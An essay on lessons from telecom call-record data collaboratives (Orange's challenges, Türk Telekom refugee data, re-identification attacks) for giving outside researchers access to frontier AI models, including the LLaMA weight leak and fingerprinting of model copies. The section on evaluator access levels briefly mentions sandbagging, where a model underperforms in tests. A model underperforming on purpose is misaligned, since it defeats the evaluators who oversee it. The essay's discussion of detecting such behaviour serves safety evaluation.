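# Lessons from corporate data-sharing collaboratives for giving outside researchers access to frontier models

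## Call records, model weights and the ways of giving outsiders access

Mobile phone operators keep a record of every call and text message on their networks. They need these records for billing, but researchers, statistical offices and relief agencies can also learn from them. After the 2010 earthquake in Haiti, for instance, researchers used them to study how people had left Port-au-Prince. Operators in many countries have since let outsiders work with such data under various conditions, but have almost never published it. A partnership in which a company lets others use its data for a public purpose is usually called a data collaborative.

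Developers of frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of their day, now face a similar request from outside researchers and safety evaluators, who want to examine models that the companies offer only through a chat window or a programming interface. Some of this work requires seeing the numbers inside the model, and anyone who obtains a copy of those numbers can run the model without the company. Both the operator and the AI developer hold something that outsiders could use for good or harm.

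### What a call detail record shows

A call detail record is the entry an operator keeps for each call or text. It lists who contacted whom, when, for how long and through which antenna. Operators also log mobile data use, according to *Mobility data to support interventions*, a page by Flowminder, a Swedish non-profit that analyses such records for governments and relief agencies. Here are four invented records for one customer on Tuesday 3 March 2026.

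| Caller | Called | Type | Start | Seconds | Caller's antenna | Called party's antenna |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7f3a | c210 | call | 06:52 | 94 | 118 | 118 |
| 7f3a | 09be | text | 10:17 | – | 342 | 77 |
| 7f3a | e58d | call | 13:40 | 611 | 342 | ? |
| 7f3a | c210 | call | 22:31 | 38 | 118 | 118 |

At 06:52 customer 7f3a rang c210 and talked for a minute and a half. Both phones were using antenna 118, so the two people were probably in the same neighbourhood. At 10:17 the customer sent a text, which has no duration, from the area of antenna 342 to someone near antenna 77. The 13:40 call with e58d lasted ten minutes. Its last field holds a question mark because e58d uses another operator. At 22:31 the customer was back at antenna 118 and rang c210 again.

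The records contain no speech or message text. The codes replace phone numbers, and each number always gets the same code, so an analyst can follow one phone through millions of lines. The antenna gives only a rough position. *Leveraging Mobile Phone Data for Migration Flows* (Luca, Barlacchi and colleagues, 2021) puts the precision at a few kilometres in the countryside and about 100 metres by 100 metres in cities, where antennas are closer together.

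One day of call records is weak evidence of where a customer lives or works. Over several months, though, the antenna that serves the phone at night is probably near the customer's home, and the one that serves it in working hours is probably near the workplace. *Data Quality and Characteristics*, a chapter in a 2026 handbook by the UN's committee of experts on big data (UN-CEBD), describes this inference and warns that it fails for people who seldom use their phones. The same records also show whom the customer calls most often, and at what hours.

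Combined across millions of customers, call records show where people actually are at a given hour or season, while a census shows where they officially live. Luca and colleagues review several studies that use such records. Isaacman and co-authors located people's homes before and after a 2014 drought in La Guajira, Colombia, and found that 90% of those who moved stayed within the region. In Turkey, Türk Telekom gave researchers a year of records that marked customers who were probably refugees, and Bakker and co-authors measured social integration by the share of refugees' calls that went to locals. The World Bank's *Poverty Mapping* notes that call activity can also help predict which areas are poor.

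These results are biased in a way that more data alone cannot fix, because the records leave out people without phones and customers of other operators. One person may also carry two SIM cards, or a family may share one. Analysts partly correct for this with a scaling factor, which is a district's census population divided by the population estimated from the records. If the census counts 100,000 residents and the estimate is 20,000, each recorded resident stands for five. This assumes that the other four behave like the recorded one, which is doubtful where phone ownership differs by age, sex or income.

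### Why operators share

Stefaan Verhulst of the GovLab, a research group that promotes data collaboratives, defined them in 2015 as collaborations in which companies, research institutions and government agencies exchange data to help solve public problems. *An Introduction to Data Collaboratives*, by Verhulst, Young and Srinivasan, distinguishes six types. The most relevant here is the trusted intermediary, an organisation that stands between the company holding the data and those who want to learn from it.

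Advocates of data sharing list six motives for a company to take part, though an operator's lawyers would probably write a different list. The company may get other data in return, or free analysis from skilled outsiders. Sharing can also improve its reputation, help it comply with regulation, serve as a form of philanthropy, or earn revenue. Telefónica, for example, sells aggregated mobile data through a service named Smart Steps.

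UN-CEBD's *Arranging Partnerships and Data Access*, another chapter of the UN handbook, discusses operators' reasons for refusing at greater length. Operators fear breaking privacy law, and they fear public anger even when the use is lawful. Their computer systems are set up for network management and commercial analysis, so extracting data for a statistical office takes staff and equipment they may not have. Many also hope to sell the same information. According to the handbook, they are often persuaded by one or two benefits that involve no payment, such as having the statistical office take over legal responsibility for the use of the data, or receiving public credit for the work. Dividing the market can also help, with the office publishing monthly commuting between cities and the operator keeping the right to sell hourly movements between neighbourhoods.

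### Four models for sharing phone data

The risk a mobile operator takes in sharing data depends largely on what leaves its premises. *On the privacy-conscientious use of mobile phone data* (de Montjoye, Gambs and colleagues, 2018) sorts the ways of sharing into four models. Its 21 authors include staff of the operators Orange and Telenor, as well as Vodafone's research arm, UNICEF and Flowminder, so the classification reflects the experience of both those who provide data and those who use it. It covers only uses in which the recipient ultimately needs statistics about groups, which excludes lending decisions and advertising aimed at individuals.

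Limited release comes closest to ordinary sharing. The operator alters the data and hands over a copy under a data use agreement, a contract that sets out who may use the data, for what purpose, under which security rules and with what right to publish. Typically, the operator includes only a sample of customers, gives each of them a new code periodically, and shifts the recorded positions of the antennas. Orange's Data for Development challenges worked this way. The operator can usually anonymise a dataset only once, so it has to choose the alterations with all later uses in mind. After release, it has no technical control over the data. De Montjoye and colleagues therefore rank re-identification first among the threats. Someone could use other information about where people have been to link records stripped of names back to them. In a dataset of 1.5 million people, four approximate places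 and times were enough to single out 95% of them. De Montjoye and colleagues recommend limited release for small or medium-sized groups of moderately trusted users who are exploring the data.

To publish without restrictions, an operator can release pre-computed indicators, such as the number of phones near each antenna by hour or a table of journeys between districts, or synthetic data, which are artificial records generated to preserve chosen statistical properties of the real ones. The operator keeps the raw records, and anyone may hold the published data because the operator doesn't need to trust the users. The first threat is to groups, since a table can expose the behaviour of an ethnic or religious minority without identifying a single member. Studies of refugees like those in Turkey show how sensitive such a table might be. The obvious drawback is that outsiders get answers only to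 questions that somebody anticipated. De Montjoye and colleagues therefore reserve this approach for well-established measures, and in 2018 they found little work on synthetic phone data.

Under remote access, the records stay with the operator or a body it authorises, and approved people analyse them remotely. These users register and sign an agreement, the operator can monitor what they do, and only aggregated results leave, sometimes after a manual check. France's Secure Access Data Center handles sensitive health data this way, using a virtual desktop and dedicated authentication hardware. Since nobody can easily carry off the whole dataset, the operator can leave it closer to its raw state and offer it in near real time. The main remaining threat is that a user looks up a particular person. Users therefore need to be highly trusted, more so than the recipients of a limited release, who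 get only a degraded copy of the data. The operator also has to spend money and staff time on the arrangement.

The last model is question-and-answer access. Outsiders send a question as code, and the operator's system runs it on the records and returns only a checked answer. Someone might ask how many people travelled from city A to city B between two dates and receive a single number. The system can refuse answers that rest on too few people, add a little random noise, and log every question. De Montjoye and colleagues recommend this model for medium to large numbers of users with fairly standard questions. How much the operator must trust these users depends on how strict it makes the checks. The first threat they list is an intruder breaking into the server, which they consider no more likely than a break-in anywhere else the operator stores the data. A user could still piece together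 facts about one person from many answers, a risk they rate as moderate if several safeguards are used together.

De Montjoye and colleagues set aside arrangements that rest on contracts alone, including those in which a trusted intermediary pools the data of several companies. Such arrangements have no technical privacy guarantees and protect privacy only as long as the institutions keep their promises. Excluding them is sensible in a paper on privacy engineering, but it leaves out much of what companies and researchers negotiate, and two of the four models need a contract anyway. Operators have since moved towards preferring to keep the data in their own systems. In *Mobile data for humanitarian action*, a study for the operators' trade association GSMA, Colquhoun, Lozano and colleagues (2026) count five models and favour those in which sensitive records stay with the operator.

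### What there is to share in a model

A language model consists of a long list of numbers, called weights, and the code that applies them. Training determines the weights, which then stay fixed while people use the model. The model also computes many intermediate values, called activations, which change with each input. The weights and activations together make up the model's internals.

Outsiders who can see a model's activations may be able to work out its weights. Suppose a single artificial unit multiplies one input by a weight *a* and another by a weight *b*, then adds the results to give its activation. An outsider who cannot see the weights observes that inputs of 2 and 3 give an activation of 4, and that inputs of 4 and 3 give 5. Solving 2*a* + 3*b* = 4 and 4*a* + 3*b* = 5 gives *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 1. Real models have billions of weights and steps that are not simple sums, but the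 risk is of the same kind. *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) warns that someone with comprehensive access to activations can infer the weights approximately, without great difficulty. Keeping the weights on the company's servers therefore does not protect them completely. *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance* (Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson, 2024) points out that nobody can retract a model that people have downloaded, so the loss is permanent once the weights are public.

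Companies may also keep checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in its training. Researchers need a series of them to find out when the model acquired an ability and what it could do just before.

Bucknall and Trager made an early attempt to find out which research needs which kind of access. They reviewed 66 AI safety papers published since 2020 and interviewed 12 researchers. Of the 37 papers by company researchers, 26 studied models the company itself had built, compared with one of the 18 academic papers. Seven interviewees, all academics, described lack of access as a main reason for choosing or dropping a project.

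The access researchers needed varied widely by field. Evaluation, which measures what a model can do and how safely it behaves, mostly required sending many prompts and reading the answers. Alignment research, which tries to make models behave as their users intend, relied on fine-tuning, or further training that changes a finished model's weights. Interpretability research, which tries to explain how a model arrives at its output, needed the most access. Its researchers read weights and activations and also alter them, for example by setting part of a model to zero to see which behaviour disappears. None of the 25 interpretability papers used only a company's programming interface.

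Bucknall and Trager left inspecting model internals out of the research interface they recommended to companies, because they considered it too sensitive and the methods too immature. They were judging the methods of 2023, and their interviewees already expected interpretability to become more important for safety testing if it matured.

### Three levels of access for evaluators

Outsiders have black-box access when they can see only a model's inputs and outputs, and white-box access when they can also inspect or change its internals. Grey-box access lies in between. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) turned these terms into three access levels, AL1 to AL3. They were responding to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which calls on companies to give outside evaluators "appropriate"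 access but does not define it. Each level combines access to the model with information about it and time to use both, and includes everything in the level before it.

| Level | Access to the model | Information, for example | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Send prompts to the model, to checkpoints and to versions without safety training; read the model's written reasoning; switch safety filters off | Subjects excluded from training, list of safeguards, brief statements about internal tests | At least 20 business days |
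| AL2 | Fine-tune on the evaluator's own data; see the probability of each piece of output; see the filters' responses | Methods behind the company's internal tests | At least 20 business days |
| AL3 | Read and change activations; choose the objective for fine-tuning; inspect the filters directly | Breakdown of training data, full internal test reports | More than 20 business days |

At AL1 an evaluator can find obvious weaknesses and give basic assurance, which Charnock and colleagues think is enough for a minor update. Prompts can cover only a small fraction of what people might type, so a dangerous ability may stay hidden. At AL2 the evaluator can try to bring it out by training the model, and the probabilities give steadier estimates from fewer trials. AL3 lets the evaluator look for signs that don't appear in the output, including signs of sandbagging, where a model performs below its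 real ability in a test. Charnock and colleagues believe companies could already provide AL2. Their evidence for AL3 comes from models with public weights, because as of January 2026 they knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box access on a closed model.

The levels are a proposal based on what companies had made public, and the access companies gave in practice did not always meet even the lowest level. For example, the outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. The levels also do not specify where the work takes place. White-box tools can run through an interface on the company's own servers, and an embedded evaluator, who works inside the company with access to some of its systems, staff and documents, might have any of the three levels of access.

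AL3 without a copy of the weights closely resembles remote access to call records, and a licence to download weights resembles a limited release, but it is unclear which of the arrangements made for call records work for models. A phone operator can remove names and blur locations before sharing records, and the recipients ultimately need only totals, whereas an interpretability researcher may need the exact values and permission to change them. A leak of call records would harm the customers in the data, while a leak of weights could harm anyone against whom the stolen model was used.

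## Orange's Data for Development challenges: copies of call records under contract

In July 2012 the mobile operator Orange invited researchers from around the world to apply for copies of call records from Ivory Coast, in a competition called Data for Development. *Mobile data challenges for human mobility analysis and humanitarian response* describes it as the first time that a large group of scientists got access to a big set of call records. Orange held a second round with records from Senegal in 2014, and Türk Telekom used the same format in 2018 to study Syrian refugees in Turkey. All three were limited releases, and each time the operator helped choose the teams that received the altered copies.

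### What the teams received

The Ivory Coast records covered 2.5 billion calls and texts among about 5 million customers, a quarter of the population, over the 150 days from 1 December 2011. The local company replaced the phone numbers with codes, and Orange's laboratory in Paris then made four datasets (Blondel, Esch and colleagues, 2012, *Data for Development*). The second round started from a full year of records and more than 9 million phone numbers (de Montjoye, Smoreda and colleagues, 2014, *D4D-Senegal*).

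| Dataset | Ivory Coast, 2012 | Senegal, 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly traffic between antennas | 150 days | One year, 1,666 antenna sites |
| Detailed movements | 50,000 customers per fortnight, by antenna, to the minute | About 300,000 customers per fortnight, by antenna site, to ten minutes |
| Long-term movements | 500,000 customers for 150 days, across 255 districts | 146,352 customers for a year, across 123 districts |
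| Who was in contact with whom | 5,000 customers, their contacts and their contacts' contacts | None |

Anyone who identifies a person's records can follow that person for as long as the code stays the same. As a compromise, Orange released one set of movements with precise positions over short periods and another with rough positions over a long period. For the precise set, it drew a new random sample every fortnight and gave everyone in it a new code, so a researcher who recognised a neighbour would lose track of her when the fortnight ended. Each sample held 50,000 of about 5 million customers, so any one customer had roughly a 1% chance of being in a given sample and a 10% chance of being in at least one of the ten.

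Orange also altered the antenna locations it shared. In Ivory Coast, it shifted them slightly, and only to protect its commercial interests. In Senegal, where privacy was a further reason, it moved each antenna site to a random point within the area closer to that site than to any other. This hid the site's exact location but still showed its neighbourhood. The Senegal samples included only people who had used their phones on more than three quarters of the days, so researchers could learn little from them about people who rarely used their phones.

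Researchers had to submit a project proposal for screening by a committee, and their institutions had to sign a legal agreement. Outside experts from universities, business, government and civil society flagged proposals with substantial ethical risks (Data Collaboratives, *Orange Telecom Data for Development Challenge*). The teams also signed non-disclosure and ethics agreements and promised not to re-identify anyone (Sharad and Danezis, 2014, *An Automated Social Graph De-anonymization Technique*). Such promises bind only the people who make them, not a thief or a stranger who gets hold of a copy, as happened with the weights of Meta's LLaMA model in 2023.

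The first challenge worked very well as a way of getting many people to look at the data. Orange received about 260 applications, and within three months the teams had written more than 80 papers. One team compared customers' movements with a city's transit network and proposed four new routes, which it calculated would cut travel time across the city by 10%.

*Telcos data for development* (2017), a slide presentation on the challenges, reports that no project could be implemented in Ivory Coast. For the second round, Sonatel, Orange's partner in Senegal, chose five themes (health, transport, agriculture, energy and national statistics) and asked ministries and other institutions for questions. It also planned in advance what would happen to the results. Even so, Salah later judged that many of the challenges' projects were exploratory and had limited consequences for policy, and that research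 took a long time even to begin to influence it.

### Why four points are enough

In 2013, between the two rounds, de Montjoye and three co-authors published the finding that four places and times single out 95% of people. The study measured unicity. *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets* (Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye, 2021) defines unicity as the share of people whose records are unique, given a certain number of points, each a place and a time, picked at random from each person's records.

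Here is an invented dataset of four customers, with the antenna each of them used at three times of day.

| Customer | 08:00 | 13:00 | 20:00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | A |
| 2 | A | B | C |
| 3 | A | D | C |
| 4 | E | D | A |

An outsider who knows only that someone was near antenna A at 08:00 has three candidates. Only one of the twelve points in the table, antenna E at 08:00, fits a single customer, so unicity with one point is 1/12, or 8%. With two points, each customer has three possible pairs. The pair A at 08:00 and B at 13:00 fits customers 1 and 2, whereas A at 08:00 and A at 20:00 fits only customer 1. Eight of the twelve pairs fit only one customer, so unicity rises to 67% with two points and to 100% with all three.

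If the operator makes the data coarser by treating A and E as one area, no single point identifies anyone any more, and only four of the twelve pairs do, so unicity with two points falls from 67% to 33%. With three points it is still 100%, so the outsider can make up for the coarser data with one more observation.

The same thing happens on a larger scale. If each point is an antenna and an hour, a network with 1,000 antennas has 2 million possible points over 2,000 hours, and about 1.6 × 10²⁵ possible sequences of four. If the operator makes both places and times ten times coarser, 20,000 points remain, which still allow 1.6 × 10¹⁷ sequences, far more than the number of people in any country. The calculation overstates how much people's movements differ, since people don't move at random. In the records that Farzanehfar and colleagues studied, the ten places a person visited most accounted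 for over 85% of activity. Measurements on real data still support the same conclusion, and de Montjoye and colleagues recommended in 2018 that operators coarsen data only a little, because further coarsening makes the data much less useful to researchers and protects customers only marginally more.

Some researchers objected that the 2013 study's dataset of 1.5 million people was small, and that people would be hard to single out in data covering a whole country. One of them, El Emam, estimated that four points would single out only about 1% of people in a dataset of some 20 million. Farzanehfar and colleagues tested the objection on three months of records from 1 million people, with places accurate to about a square kilometre and times to the hour. Two points singled out 69% of them, three points 93% and four points 98%. They also applied El Emam's method to a sample of 200,000 people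 to predict the share that two points would single out among the full million. The method predicted 30%, but the true figure was about 70%.

The study's statistical model extrapolates that four points would be enough to uniquely identify 93% of people in a dataset of 60 million, but the proven lower bound is only 22%. With five points, the lower bound rises to 87%. I would put more weight on the study's measurements than on its model, but even 22% is far above the 5% risk that the UN's Centre for Humanitarian Data accepts.

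Unicity does not measure how many customers a participant could have named. To name someone, a participant needs points already tied to that person, perhaps from social media posts with a location or from watching the person make a call. Even then, the only matching record may belong to somebody else, because the person sought may not be in the sample. This doubt was considerable in Ivory Coast, where Orange's fortnightly samples held about 1% of its customers. It would have been smaller for someone who already knew that a particular person was in the data.

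### The attack that the organisers requested

Before releasing the Ivory Coast data, the organisers asked Sharad and Danezis, two computer scientists at British universities, to test how well it protected customers. Their published work focuses on the fourth dataset, which showed who was in contact with whom. Each entry was a sub-graph, a small network around one customer that included the customer's contacts and those contacts' own contacts. A person who appeared in two sub-graphs had a different code in each, which was meant to stop anyone from joining the sub-graphs into a larger network that would be easier to match with real people.

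The organisers first planned to release about 8,300 sub-graphs with every link inside them, along with the number, length and direction of the calls. Sharad and Danezis found a simple way to match the same customer across sub-graphs. Suppose a customer has three contacts, who have 8, 19 and 25 contacts of their own. The list 3, 8, 19, 25 works like a signature. Because the first scheme kept all the links around a direct contact, the same person had the same signature in both sub-graphs, even if the codes differed. In a test on a public social network, this method recognised all 900 pairs of entries that belonged to the same person and correctly rejected 99.98% of the pairs that did not.

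After this warning, the organisers cut the number of sub-graphs to 5,000. They deleted the links among contacts' contacts and removed the number, length and direction of calls. They also left out phones that their owners rented to passers-by, which were easy to recognise from their many outgoing calls. After these changes, the signature no longer worked.

Sharad and Danezis then built an attack that did not need a person to find the weak spot. They counted how many of each person's contacts had up to 15 contacts of their own, how many had 16 to 30, and so on. They trained a machine-learning program on pairs that belonged to the same person and pairs that didn't, and it learned which counts tended to survive the alterations. It then scored pairs it had not seen. The table gives the share of true pairs it found when allowed to mistake 0.1% of the false pairs for true ones.

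| Position of the person in the two sub-graphs | Epinions, first scheme | Epinions, revised scheme | Pokec, first scheme | Pokec, revised scheme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the centre or a direct contact in both | 90.4% | 52.9% | 42.9% | 16.3% |
| A contact's contact in one | 46.8% | 26.0% | 11.6% | 6.4% |
| A contact's contact in both | 17.4% | 7.3% | 12.6% | 12.1% |
| All positions together | 17.8% | 5.9% | 10.4% | 6.1% |

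These tests used public social networks, not Orange's data. Epinions was a consumer review site whose members marked whom they trusted, and Pokec is a Slovak social network. Sharad and Danezis also chose large sub-graphs and excluded people with five or fewer contacts, so the rates for ordinary phone customers may well be lower. When they trained the program on one network and tested it on the other, the rates for the easiest pairs under the revised scheme fell to 6.6% and 5.4%. An attacker would so do best with call records from a similar operator, and Sharad and Danezis thought a serious attacker could find some.

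Even an error rate of 0.1% can produce many wrong matches, because there are so many false pairs. If two sub-graphs of 1,000 people each have 20 people in common, the attacker has 1 million pairs to check, and 0.1% of the false ones makes about 1,000 wrong matches. At the best rate of 52.9%, the attack would find about 11 of the 20 true pairs, so about 99 out of 100 reported matches would be wrong. The 5,000 sub-graphs also form about 12.5 million possible pairs of sub-graphs.

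A careful attacker can improve on this by comparing only the direct contacts in each sub-graph. If each has 50, there are 2,500 pairs and two or three wrong matches. If two people appear in both groups, the attack would find about one of them, and one match in three or four would be right. The attacker could also repeat the comparison for each fortnight, because the codes within each sub-graph stayed the same, and keep the pairs that matched most often. Wrong matches tended to fall on people close to the right one, which could help somebody looking for a particular circle of friends. These matches only link one code to another, so the attacker would still need outside information to attach a name.

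Sharad and Danezis concluded that neither scheme was fit for public release and that the organisers had been prudent to require contracts. Their early test was clearly useful because it exposed an almost perfect attack while Orange could still change the data. But the teams already had their copies when Sharad and Danezis published the automated attack in 2014. An AI developer could likewise ask outsiders to try to undo a model's safety training before it lends out the weights, but the result would cover only the methods known at the time.

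The Senegal release did not include a contact network. An external ethics panel reviewed applications and could ask for changes to reports and papers. According to Salah, the panel drew attention in its report to the privacy of groups, for which it found no accepted standard.

### Refugees as a group

This problem became much more pressing in Turkey, where the data were meant for studying one vulnerable group. *Data for Refugees* (Salah, Pentland and colleagues, 2018) describes records from 992,457 Türk Telekom customers during 2017, including 184,949 whom the company had flagged as probable refugees. It flagged customers who had an identity number for refugees and foreigners, had registered with a Syrian passport or used a special tariff for refugees. It included all the flagged customers it could, but only a sample of Turkish citizens. The three datasets resembled those from Senegal, except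 that the first digit of a customer's code showed whether the person was probably a refugee.

A project evaluation committee and the scientific committee jointly decided who would get the data. The evaluation committee's members came from universities, aid organisations, Türk Telekom and two ministries, and included Syrian refugees. Applicants had to name everyone who would use the data, and the project leader had to hold a permanent post. The committee rejected projects that had commercial aims or might endanger individuals or groups. Türk Telekom's lawyers wrote the user agreement, and an ethics committee at Boğaziçi University approved it. Thirty groups completed the challenge.

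Salah and colleagues thought errors in the flag added protection, because nobody could be certain that a particular phone belonged to a refugee. They had planned to add errors on purpose but decided that the flag was already unreliable enough. They also wrote that it was impossible to identify natural persons with the database. That is hard to reconcile with the research on unicity, some of it by their own co-author de Montjoye. Five months later, de Montjoye and his 2018 co-authors called blanket assurances of anonymity unacceptable.

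Even if the refugee flag protected every individual, it would do little to protect refugees as a group. If one flagged customer in ten were not a refugee, a police officer could not be sure about any single phone, but 5,000 flagged phones in one district would still show where to look for refugees. The hourly totals for each antenna are usually the safest of the datasets because they don't track individuals, but these included a separate count of refugees' calls and so showed where refugees were.

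The teams' own results show how such information might be misused. Some teams traced refugees who came to the Turkish city of Ordu for the hazelnut harvest and could tell which cities they had left, how long they stayed and where around Ordu they worked. One study looked at undeclared employment, and another, reviewed by Luca and colleagues, found that the presence and integration of refugees affected political outcomes. Knowledge that helps an aid agency put services in the right place could also help a hostile government plan raids. A similar danger arose in Ivory Coast, which has a history of civil war. Salah and three co-authors had used the records from that country to infer customers' religion from regular visits to a basilica on Christian holidays.

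Vinck, Pham and Salah (2019) write in *"Do no harm" in the age of Big Data* that the organisers addressed the ethical problems "imperfectly". Türk Telekom relied on the general agreement that customers accept when they buy a phone line, and Vinck and colleagues concede that informed consent is largely absent from research on call records. Refugees are in an especially weak position because they often have to hand over personal data to receive help. Vinck and colleagues thought consent needed a fundamental rethink, which was more than the challenge could achieve, so it concentrated on reducing risk and giving refugees a voice in the committee.

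They also acknowledge that a company wants to control what researchers publish both to protect the people in the data and to stay on good terms with those in power. Research on refugees can show how well a government is doing its job, so outsiders have difficulty telling the two motives apart, particularly where courts and the press are weak. AI companies that can remove passages from an evaluator's report face a similar conflict of interest.

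The user agreement required the teams to destroy their copies at the end of the project, partly because a server that is secure today may not withstand future methods of attack. The evaluation committee reviewed reports and publications for risks during the challenge, but it then disbanded, so nobody could screen later papers.

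## Meta's LLaMA: model weights given to approved researchers in 2023

On 24 February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models, and invited researchers to apply for copies of the weights. Like Orange, Meta chose the recipients and bound them by contract, but it gave them the complete models instead of altered samples. A week later someone posted the files on the web forum 4chan, where anybody could download them.

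### What Meta offered and on what terms

The LLaMA models had 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters, or weights. Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) argued that few researchers could study large models because running them took so much computing power, and that this held back work on bias, toxicity and misinformation. It said smaller models would let more people take part. Meta reported that the 13-billion-parameter model outperformed OpenAI's GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, on many benchmarks. The smaller model ran on a single data-centre chip that cost a few dollars an hour to rent.

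The LLaMA paper linked to an application form for researchers. Meta considered applications from academics, people in government and civil society, and industrial laboratories, and decided case by case. Successful applicants got a download link.

They also had to accept Meta's *LLaMA License Agreement*, which allowed only non-commercial research and ruled out military use and surveillance. The licence was personal, Meta could revoke it at any time, and any breach ended it automatically. It set no security requirements for storing the weights, gave Meta no right to inspect the storage, and did not require anyone to delete the files when the licence ended. Türk Telekom's contract for its refugee data had at least required the teams to destroy their copies.

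The licence's wording on redistribution was also loose. Researchers could not transfer or sublicense their rights, but they could "reproduce, distribute, and create derivative works" for their own non-commercial research, provided they attached a specified notice to copies they distributed. An anonymous public upload could hardly count as the uploader's own research, but a company that wanted only named people to have the weights would have needed a much stricter licence.

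### The leak and Meta's response

The files appeared on 3 March as a torrent, a form of file sharing in which downloaders also pass pieces of the file to others, so there is no central server to shut down. The Verge's *Meta's powerful AI language model has leaked online* (2023) quoted Matthew Di Ferrante, an engineer who had compared the leaked files with Meta's official ones and found that they matched. Meta would not discuss where the leak came from, but acknowledged that some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process".

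Shawn Presser, an independent researcher who posts online as shawwn, began downloading the torrent and expected it to take more than 16 hours. Among the first files to arrive was a working download link, apparently the one Meta had sent to the leaker, who had included it by accident. The link delivered 220 megabytes a second. At two bytes per parameter, the four models total about 236 gigabytes, which would take about 18 minutes to download at that speed. Presser told everyone about the link, and Meta closed it within two hours. About 90 minutes after that, Presser had copied everything to a storage service that charges nothing for downloads.

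Meta then turned to copyright law. By early March it had asked GitHub, a site where programmers share code, to remove one user's LLaMA repository, according to Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* (2023). On 20 March a contractor for Meta sent GitHub another notice, against Presser's download script. GitHub applied it to 403 repositories, nearly all of them other users' copies of the script. This removed an easy way to find the weights but did not remove the weights themselves.

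In June two US senators, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, about the leak. They asked him to say by 15 June how many researchers Meta had approved and by what criteria, what it had done to prevent the weights from spreading, and whether it had considered offering the model through an interface or in a restricted environment on its own machines. Zuckerberg declined to comment to VentureBeat but told Meta's staff that the company remained committed to open science. Meta does not appear to have published a written answer, and the number of approved researchers is still unknown.

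### Why the contract could not undo the leak

A contract works by giving a company remedies after a breach. Meta could end the leaker's licence, but the leaker and everyone else who had the files would still have them. It could sue for damages, but it would first have to prove who was responsible, and it never publicly named anyone. The thousands of people who downloaded the torrent had not applied to Meta for access. The licence purported to bind anyone who used the software, but to enforce it Meta would have had to find these people one by one, in many countries.

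The copies were also perfect, so anyone with LLaMA's files had the same model as Meta's own engineers. They could train it further, and Meta had no way to see what they did with it. A thief with one of Orange's samples would have had only a small, ageing part of the company's records.

In February 2025, two years after the leak, Hugging Face's *llama-7b* page still offered the smallest model's weights to the public. The page carried a note that the weights were only for people Meta had already approved who had lost their copy or had trouble converting it. It showed 193,615 downloads in a month. Meta had published better models by then and had little reason to object. Many of the downloads were probably automated or repeated, but the note clearly wasn't controlling access.

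### What marking each copy could have done

Meta could have given every researcher a slightly different copy. *Efficient, Robust, and Anti-Collusion Fingerprinting of Image Diffusion Models* (2026) describes how the owner of an image generator can insert a unique identifier, or fingerprint, into each user's copy and later trace a copy that turns up elsewhere. Di Ferrante's comparison suggests that LLaMA's files had no such marks, since marked copies would not have matched each other.

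A fingerprint for a language model can be a secret prompt paired with an odd reply that the owner has trained the model to give. *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a scheme in which the owner prepares a large stock of fingerprints and randomly chooses which ones go into each copy. If there are 2,048 fingerprints and each has a 24.3% chance of going into a copy, a copy contains about 498. If a copy leaks, the owner tries all the prompts on it and compares the fingerprints it contains with the list for each recipient. All 498 will be on the list of the recipient whose copy leaked, and about 121 will be on any other recipient's list by chance.

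Recipients could try to defeat this by pooling their copies. If three of them removed every fingerprint not present in all three copies, about 29 would remain. All 29 would be on each culprit's list, but only about seven would be on an innocent recipient's. *Scalable Fingerprinting* reports almost perfect detection in simulated attacks by three recipients once the stock exceeded 2,048 fingerprints. Catching larger groups requires more fingerprints.

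These results don't show how well a mark would survive further training, which is one of the main things researchers want to do with weights. *ZK-Trace* (2026) treats survival under modification as a separate property from proving who owns a model or identifying who received a copy. A mark also shows only whose copy leaked, not whether the researcher uploaded the files on purpose or had a laptop stolen. Because fingerprints change the weights slightly, two laboratories studying the exact values inside a model would be working with slightly different values.

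Marking would probably have added little in LLaMA's case. Presser thought that Meta could already identify the recipient by matching the link in the torrent against its own list of links. If the leaker had left the link out, a fingerprint would have been useful evidence. But even if Meta had identified the leaker, the files would still have been public. The best argument for marking is deterrence, because a researcher who knows that a copy is traceable has more to lose by sharing it.

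### A failure of vetting or a gain for research

*Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023), from Senator Josh Hawley's office, says that Meta's vetting and safeguards "appear to have been minimal". The senators thought Meta should have known that the model would spread. They also objected that LLaMA would write a message from a supposed son in trouble asking for money, a request that ChatGPT refused. The vetting is hard to judge without knowing the number of applicants and the criteria. The leak shows that the screening was imperfect, but it doesn't show that it was minimal, because a single untrustworthy recipient was enough to cause the leak.

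Others welcomed the result. Di Ferrante thought open systems would help prevent a monopoly, and *Runaway LLaMA*, a commentary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, predicted that valuable experiments would follow. It also noted the irony that bad actors would use the leaked weights while conscientious researchers kept to Meta's terms. A Stanford team had trained LLaMA to follow instructions and was withholding the weights of its version, Alpaca, while it talked to Meta.

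Alpaca is weak evidence for the benefits of the leak, though, because approved researchers could have done such work under the licence anyway. The leak added the work of people whom Meta had not approved or who had never applied. Some of that work was certainly useful, but nobody has measured it separately. Stella Biderman, who directed the research group EleutherAI, also expected the leak to do harm, because companies would trust academics less and find it harder to release things.

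The harm seems to have been modest. The senators cited automated conversations on the dating app Tinder, but otherwise mostly warned of harms that might happen. Christopher Manning, director of Stanford's AI laboratory, told VentureBeat that LLaMA was smaller and less capable than the leading companies' models and that its release was not an unacceptable risk. A government-backed institute in the United Arab Emirates had by then published a model that Manning considered better, so keeping LLaMA secret would have made little difference. This argument depends on the state of the field in 2023 and would not apply to the leak of a model well ahead of anything public.

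There is no good evidence that the leak caused Meta's later, more open policy, though that policy is sometimes taken as proof that the leak turned out well. In July 2023 Meta released Llama 2 under a licence that also permitted commercial use, and people could download it after giving their contact details. But Meta had presented the first LLaMA as a contribution to open science before the leak, and the senators cited its chief AI scientist as saying that open models were key to its commercial success. The leak may have made the decision to release Llama 2 more openly easier by showing that wide circulation caused no disaster.

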